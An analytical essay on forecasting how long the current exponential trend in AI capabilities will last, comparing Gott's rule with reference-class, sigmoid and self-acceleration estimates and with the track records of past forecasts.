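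If both estimates applied to the same systems, the pace would now be about 3.6 times what it was in early 2024. By the threefold rule, the trend that began in 2019 would already have ended, and the new trend, 14 months old in December 2026, would have a median of 14 more months to run. The evidence is thin, because Epoch AI measured the best model from any company while METR used one company's internal index. Even so, it shows that the seven-year estimate depends on treating recent accelerations as too small to count.

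The cause of the speed-up matters because AI help could compound, whereas extra spending is limited by the money available. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on METR's Anthropic study, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the study attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI. She calculates that methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, since they are only one input. If research labour and computation for experiments matter about equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff say about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra says, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

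Outsiders can't check the main premise, because the published version leaves out METR's reasons for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also disputes METR's estimate that 80 per cent of the speed-up is due to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. When he counts that computing power separately, AI's share falls below half. On this account, the speed-up depends on spending that can't keep growing at its present rate.

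Whether the process could run away depends on a number researchers call *r*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines it as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is above one, each doubling of research effort therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and progress keeps accelerating even without new chips. If *r* is below one, each round of gains is smaller than the last, and the acceleration dies out.

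Estimates of *r* may be too high because some methods help only in larger models, and past growth in computation made those methods look better than they would on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks this bias is small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that means each gain leads to a further gain a fifth or a tenth as large, all the later gains together add only 11 to 25 per cent to the original one. AI would then make the trend somewhat steeper without ending it. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Erdil gave about a 10 per cent chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would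 become ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

These estimates differ too much to give one number, but they make a change of shape in the next few years more likely than Gott's rule implies. Spending growth has to slow within about five years, and self-acceleration has a real chance of arriving before then. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 20 per cent chance of ending the trend within three years and uses the gamma formula, with four endings in 60 years, for all other causes. The chance that the trend keeps its shape for three more years is then 0.84 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 54 per cent, compared with 70 per cent under Gott's rule. The median time remaining is a little over three years, and the trend could end in a slowdown or a speed-up.

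### How much weight the outside view keeps

People often say they give some weight to the outside view and some to the inside view, and choose the weights by feel. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, objects to this habit and to the term. He lists things people call an outside view, including extrapolated trends, priors, deference to experts and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of the term's uses involve a reference class. Forecasting from a real reference class has a good record, and he thinks people extend its reputation to other methods without justification. He wants them to name the method instead of calling it an outside view.

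One reviewer of the post agreed that people should say what they mean but wanted to keep the distinction, because remembering the outside view had often improved the reviewer's forecasts. Kokotajlo accepted that the milder advice was sensible but still preferred the stronger version.

His complaint applies to the seven-year estimate. It is a prior, because there is no record of earlier AI eras to base it on, and the success of reference class forecasting in project planning is no reason to trust it.

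The gamma formula also sets the weights better than intuition can. It weights the age of the trend by its share of all the years of evidence. That share is 100% when a forecaster knows nothing else and about a tenth when there are 60 years of evidence from other cases. Davidson's method similarly shifts weight towards the rival models that predicted what happened. Both methods need judgment at the start, but the evidence then determines how far the weights move.

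More knowledge narrows the range less than people tend to expect. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates when well-informed experts still disagree. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. Kokotajlo, known for expecting AI very soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at almost everything, and an 80 per cent range from 2027 to some time after 2050.

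These forecasts are about when AI reaches a level, so their medians don't apply to the end of the trend, but the widths of their ranges can be compared with the width from Gott's rule, which uses only the trend's age. The top of Ord's range is 33 times the bottom, and the top of Kokotajlo's is at least 25 times the bottom. Gott's rule gives a seven-year-old trend an 80 per cent range of about nine months to 63 years, a factor of 81. Measured by these ratios, Ord's range is still about 40 per cent as wide as Gott's, and Kokotajlo's is at least 30 per cent as wide.

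## How such forecasts have turned out

Gott began testing his rule on 27 May 1993, the day he published it. He used *The New Yorker* to find the 44 plays and musicals then open on and off Broadway, and rang each theatre to ask how long its show had been running. The rule's 95 per cent range for a show's remaining run was 1/39 to 39 times its age that day. By 2016, Ord reports, 42 of the 44 had closed, all inside the range. Gott made the same forecast for the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, and about 94 per cent left office inside the range.

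Under the rule, about two of the 42 closed shows should have fallen outside the range, and there was a 12 per cent chance that none would. Both tests therefore came out much as expected. A separate study supports the idea that how long something has lasted helps predict how much longer it will last. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, whom Gott quotes, examined 2,256 leaders and found that time already spent in power predicted further time in power better than any other variable they tried.

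### Why the success rate shows little

The shows would have passed this test no matter how long shows usually last, because on any evening about 95 per cent of the open shows are in the middle 95 per cent of their runs. The same is true of leaders, or of anything else sampled without regard to age.

Gott calculated from actuarial tables that his 95 per cent range would be correct for 96 per cent of people alive in 1993. Yet Caves points out that the rule gives a one-month-old baby a 2.5 per cent chance of dying within a day. The rule underestimates how long babies will live and overestimates how long old people will live, and a success rate for all ages combined hides both errors. Gott notes that the success rate is highest for the middle-aged and lower for the very young and very old, so tests should focus on those two groups.

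The 95 per cent range is also very wide. Gott's 2007 paper gives enough detail to work out the elapsed and remaining times for 15 things that have since ended, and all 15 remaining times fell inside the range. The table shows eight of them.

| Case | Elapsed time at the forecast | Remaining time | Remaining as a multiple of elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* (play) | 7 days | 10 days | 1.4 |
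| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* (musical) | 24 days | 765 days | 32 |
| *Oleanna* (play) | 226 days | 234 days | 1.04 |
| *Miss Saigon* (musical) | 777 days | 2,803 days | 3.6 |
| *Cats* (musical) | 3,885 days | 2,663 days | 0.69 |
| Bill Clinton's presidency | 127 days | 2,795 days | 22 |
| Democratic control of the US House | 14,024 days | 586 days | 0.04 |
| Marriage of Prince Charles and Princess Diana | 11.8 years | 3.3 years | 0.28 |

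The 50 per cent range runs from a third to three times the elapsed time. Six of the 15 cases fall inside it, compared with an expected seven or eight, and six of the 15 lasted at least as long again. These results agree with the rule as well as such a small sample can. But Gott picked these examples, and two of them, Democratic control of the House and of the Senate, ended on the same day.

The forecast range for Clinton's presidency narrowed considerably when the forecast used more than his time in office so far. After he had served 127 days, Gott's rule gave a range of 3 to 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents gave 72 to 4,295, and allowing for the two-term limit and past rates of re-election, death and resignation gave 226 to 2,796. Clinton served 2,795 more days, which was within all three ranges. The top of Gott's range was about 1,500 times its bottom, compared with 12 times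 for the last range. Gott acknowledges that his range is wider, and compares his rule to a telescope that places a star correctly inside a larger box.

### Six dogs and two baseball clubs

Caves wanted a test at a known age, so in December 1999 he collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and had the list notarised. He then offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it wouldn't live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. If each dog had an even chance of living that long, as the rule implied, Gott could expect to win $3,000 overall, with an 11 per cent risk of losing money.

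Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets". He also said that the rule applies to a random dog from the list, or to all 24, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. In 2008 Caves contacted the owners again and found that all six dogs had died. Under Gott's rule, the chance of six dogs of that age all dying within eight and a half years is less than one per cent.

Gott's defence works only for forecasts about whole samples, but he had published forecasts for particular things of known age, including *Nature* and the human species. Using the rule on a seven-year-old trend is also a forecast about a particular thing. The bet is strong evidence against applying the rule to anything whose age is known. It is weaker evidence about trends whose usual duration is unknown, because people know roughly how long dogs live, and Caves chose them for that reason.

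Baseball was a less one-sided test. In 1996 Gott forecast, with 95 per cent confidence, that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. In June 2008 Caves applied the rule to the Chicago Cubs, whose last title was in 1908, and got an even chance that they would go another 99 years without one. If each of the 30 clubs were equally likely to win every season, the probability of such a drought would be 3.5 per cent. Caves thought the rule's forecast unreasonable because players and owners change within a few years. The Cubs won in November 2016.

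Both titles fell inside Gott's 95 per cent ranges. A fair way to compare the two methods is by the probability each gave to the season in which the title came. The equal-chances method gave the Cubs' 2016 title about three times the probability that Gott's rule did, and the White Sox title about two and a half times, so the two titles together favour equal chances by about seven to one. But both clubs attracted attention because of their droughts, and a club whose drought continued should count too. Cleveland, which lost the 2016 World Series to the Cubs, last won in 1948 and had not won again by the end of 2025. Including it reduces the ratio to about five to one.

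### How people forecast from elapsed time

In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum published experiments on whether people reason like Gott or like Caves. They gave students a single figure and asked them to guess a total from it, such as a man's age at death given that he was 39, or a film's final takings given what it had taken so far. Each student saw one value for each kind of question, and the researchers compared the median guess with the best forecast from real records.

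The students' guesses followed a different pattern for each kind of thing.

- **Film takings and poems.** Most are small and a few are enormous, so the best forecast multiplies the amount so far by a constant. The students did roughly that, as someone using Gott's rule would.
- **Lifespans and film running times.** These cluster around an average, so the best forecast stays close to the average until the present value approaches it. The students' guesses did the same.
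- **Terms in the US House of Representatives.** The best forecast adds roughly the same number of years however long the member has served, and the students did that too.

People also got the pattern right for the reigns of pharaohs, but their guesses were too long, probably because they overestimated how long pharaohs ruled. Guesses about familiar things therefore matched what Caves recommends, and they used something like Gott's rule only where the records justify it.

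Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei objected in 2008 that the medians could make the students look wiser than they were. Even if each student remembered only two or three examples, the group's median would come close to the best forecast. Still, the students had some examples to draw on, while people forecasting AI have none. The forecasts about pharaohs show how people can go wrong when they have to imagine examples.

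### What METR measures

The 2026 dispute over AI is mostly about METR's time horizons. In early 2026, METR calculated them in four steps.

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. There are 228.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks there were too few usable times, so experts' values took their place.
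3. Each AI system attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) models the chance that a system completes a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1.

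A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A system with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail reliably at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so their two hours resemble a new contractor's more than an experienced employee's.

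Critics have found the growth rate more robust than the individual horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

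None of this shows where a ceiling might be. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

### The Wharton forecast

The forecast that Alexander mocks comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint, so by their reading growth had already begun to slow.

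A sigmoid levels off at twice its midpoint height. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling can't have been far above four and a half hours. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of just under five hours and a very wide margin of error, but the Wharton data stop one model earlier. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reproduces a chart that compares the next model released after the analysis with the fitted curve. Soon afterwards, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* put the longest horizon at 12 hours.

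The fitting method explains much of the result. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally at five seconds and at two hours. The Wharton team minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, so the early models, with horizons of seconds or a few minutes, hardly count, and the curve's shape depends on the last few points. Their sigmoid typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. The team concede that this comparison is unfair, because the two curves minimise different errors, and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

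Their second model, whose forecast came due later, multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for reasoning, so growth in one can make up for a slowdown in the other. They prove that, in a simplified version where several evenly spaced sigmoids multiply together, growth continues until the last sigmoid passes its midpoint, and the total then stays within a factor of four of its ceiling. Fitted to the data, the two-sigmoid model put the midpoint for basic abilities in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. It tracked METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

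The Wharton forecast was wrong. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The seven-month exponential that the Wharton team criticized was also too low. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, it gives about ten hours by November 2026, a quarter of a working week. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, so the gap is approximate. Naam's evidence that real work lags benchmarks also applies here, but the Wharton forecast was about METR's measure.

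In February, the team had called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts of it were. They also said the real question was whether another breakthrough as big as reasoning would come, which the data couldn't answer. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *Position*, keeps those aims in its abstract, but its title is now the unqualified "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

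### Early calls of a bend, and trends that did bend

The Wharton forecast ranks first in what Alexander calls the "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Solar power projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report from the International Energy Agency (which Alexander misnames), rank second. Edition after edition projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. United Nations projections of birth rates rank third. For country after country with falling birth rates, the UN projected that the fall was about to slow, but it continued at the same pace.

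The two institutions repeated these failures for years. The agency does say, however, that its scenarios show where given policies would lead and aren't forecasts. The UN's expectation may also be coming true in South Korea, where the fertility rate rose in 2024 after eight years of decline. Alexander notes this possible turn and adds that rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

But counting failed forecasts overstates the evidence against predicting that a trend will soon bend. Suppose that a trend lasts 20 years, and every year one person forecasts that it will bend within the year while another forecasts that it won't. The first is wrong 19 times and the second only once, even if neither knows anything about the trend, because their scores depend only on how long it lasts. A fair comparison has to count trends rather than forecasts, and Alexander's list has only three trends.

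He also chose them to illustrate one kind of mistake. He grants that people extrapolate too far as well, and says only that it is "cheap and easy" to make fun of them. Examples of that mistake are just as easy to find, and they include the airspeed record and Spain's economic expansion. Spanish output grew every year from 1994 to 2008, fell by almost 4 per cent in 2009, and took until about 2017 to recover. At the start of 2008 the expansion was 14 years old, so Gott's rule gave a median of 14 more years and only a 7 per cent chance that it would end within one.

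AI has had two earlier booms. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In the mid-1970s the British and American governments cut their funding sharply, in what people later called the first AI winter. A second boom, in programs that encoded experts' knowledge as rules, began around 1980. It collapsed from 1987, at about seven years old, the same age as the present trend in 2026. Nobody in those decades had a measure like METR's, so these were booms in money and expectations more than in any recorded ability, but the second shows that enthusiasm about AI can end abruptly after seven years.

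### Forecasts scored in bulk

Better evidence comes from scoring many forecasts made by one method. In 2016 J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies. For each year in the records, they used only the data up to that year to estimate how fast the cost had been falling, extrapolated that rate, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. They modeled the logarithm of the cost as falling steadily, with random shocks whose effects are permanent. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error in a forecast *τ* years ahead from *m* years of data is proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*.

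Forecast errors come from future shocks and from not knowing the true rate. The two sources contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. With seven years of data, the typical error seven years ahead is 2.3 times the error two years ahead. Once the model also allowed for shocks in successive years being related, the errors across technologies and horizons followed nearly the same distribution. Extrapolation therefore worked in the sense that its errors were about as large as the model predicted.

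This gives some support to extending a trend unless there is a reason to expect a bend. But Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose costs showed no clear fall, so trends that died out early are missing. Their model also doesn't allow for a trend ending, only for the forecaster having estimated its rate badly, and it covers costs per unit rather than what AI systems can do.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the broadest scoring of AI forecasts so far. It covers 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, Todd himself and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events. Nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters and the public were furthest off.

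| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's score for AI on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's score for AI on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters' 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters' annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
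| Researchers' median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now were right. Todd's own forecast of AI revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

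He says his early forecasts missed because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. Gott's rule wouldn't have settled the question, because the result depends on which trend you apply it to. If we date the faster trend from April 2024, it was 11 months old in March 2025, and the rule gave it only a 37 per cent chance of lasting until October 2026. Counting from 2019 gives about 79 per cent.

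All these forecasts cover the same 18 months of the same technology, so their results are closer to one surprise than to dozens. A single slow year would have made most of them too high. The results are good evidence that informed people were too quick to expect a return to the slower pace, but they can't show how long the faster pace will last.

### A test on trends that have ended

Nobody seems to have tested Gott's rule on a proper sample of technological trends. Such a test would need a list of trends that someone could have drawn up at the time, for instance every published series that had doubled three times at a steady rate. Old trade journals and statistical yearbooks would be better sources than later histories, which leave out the trends that fizzled. Before looking at what happened next, the compilers would also have to decide when each trend started, how to measure time and how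 large a change counts as an end.

The forecasts then have to start from a fixed age, because testing trends at random points in their lives would repeat Gott's test of the plays. A useful test would measure what share of the trends that reached seven years also reached 14. That share is a half under Gott's rule and a quarter under the steeper distribution with α = 2. Telling those two apart reliably takes about 30 independent trends, which are hard to find because memory chips, processors and displays share suppliers and customers and may all slow down together.

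The sample must include trends that are still running, because leaving them out would make trends look shorter than they are. By Gott's rule, one in four seven-year-old trends should still be going 21 years later. The list would therefore have to start with trends that were seven years old by about 2005, and use survival statistics to handle those that haven't ended.

Finally, Gott's rule should be tested against a constant hazard rate, a fitted S-curve and a forecast from the histories of similar trends. Each method would be used to assign probabilities for the same cases, and the best would be the one that gave the highest probability to what happened. Fitted S-curves would probably do badly, because early data are a poor guide to where the ceiling is. It is much harder to guess how Gott's rule would compare with forecasts from the histories of similar trends.
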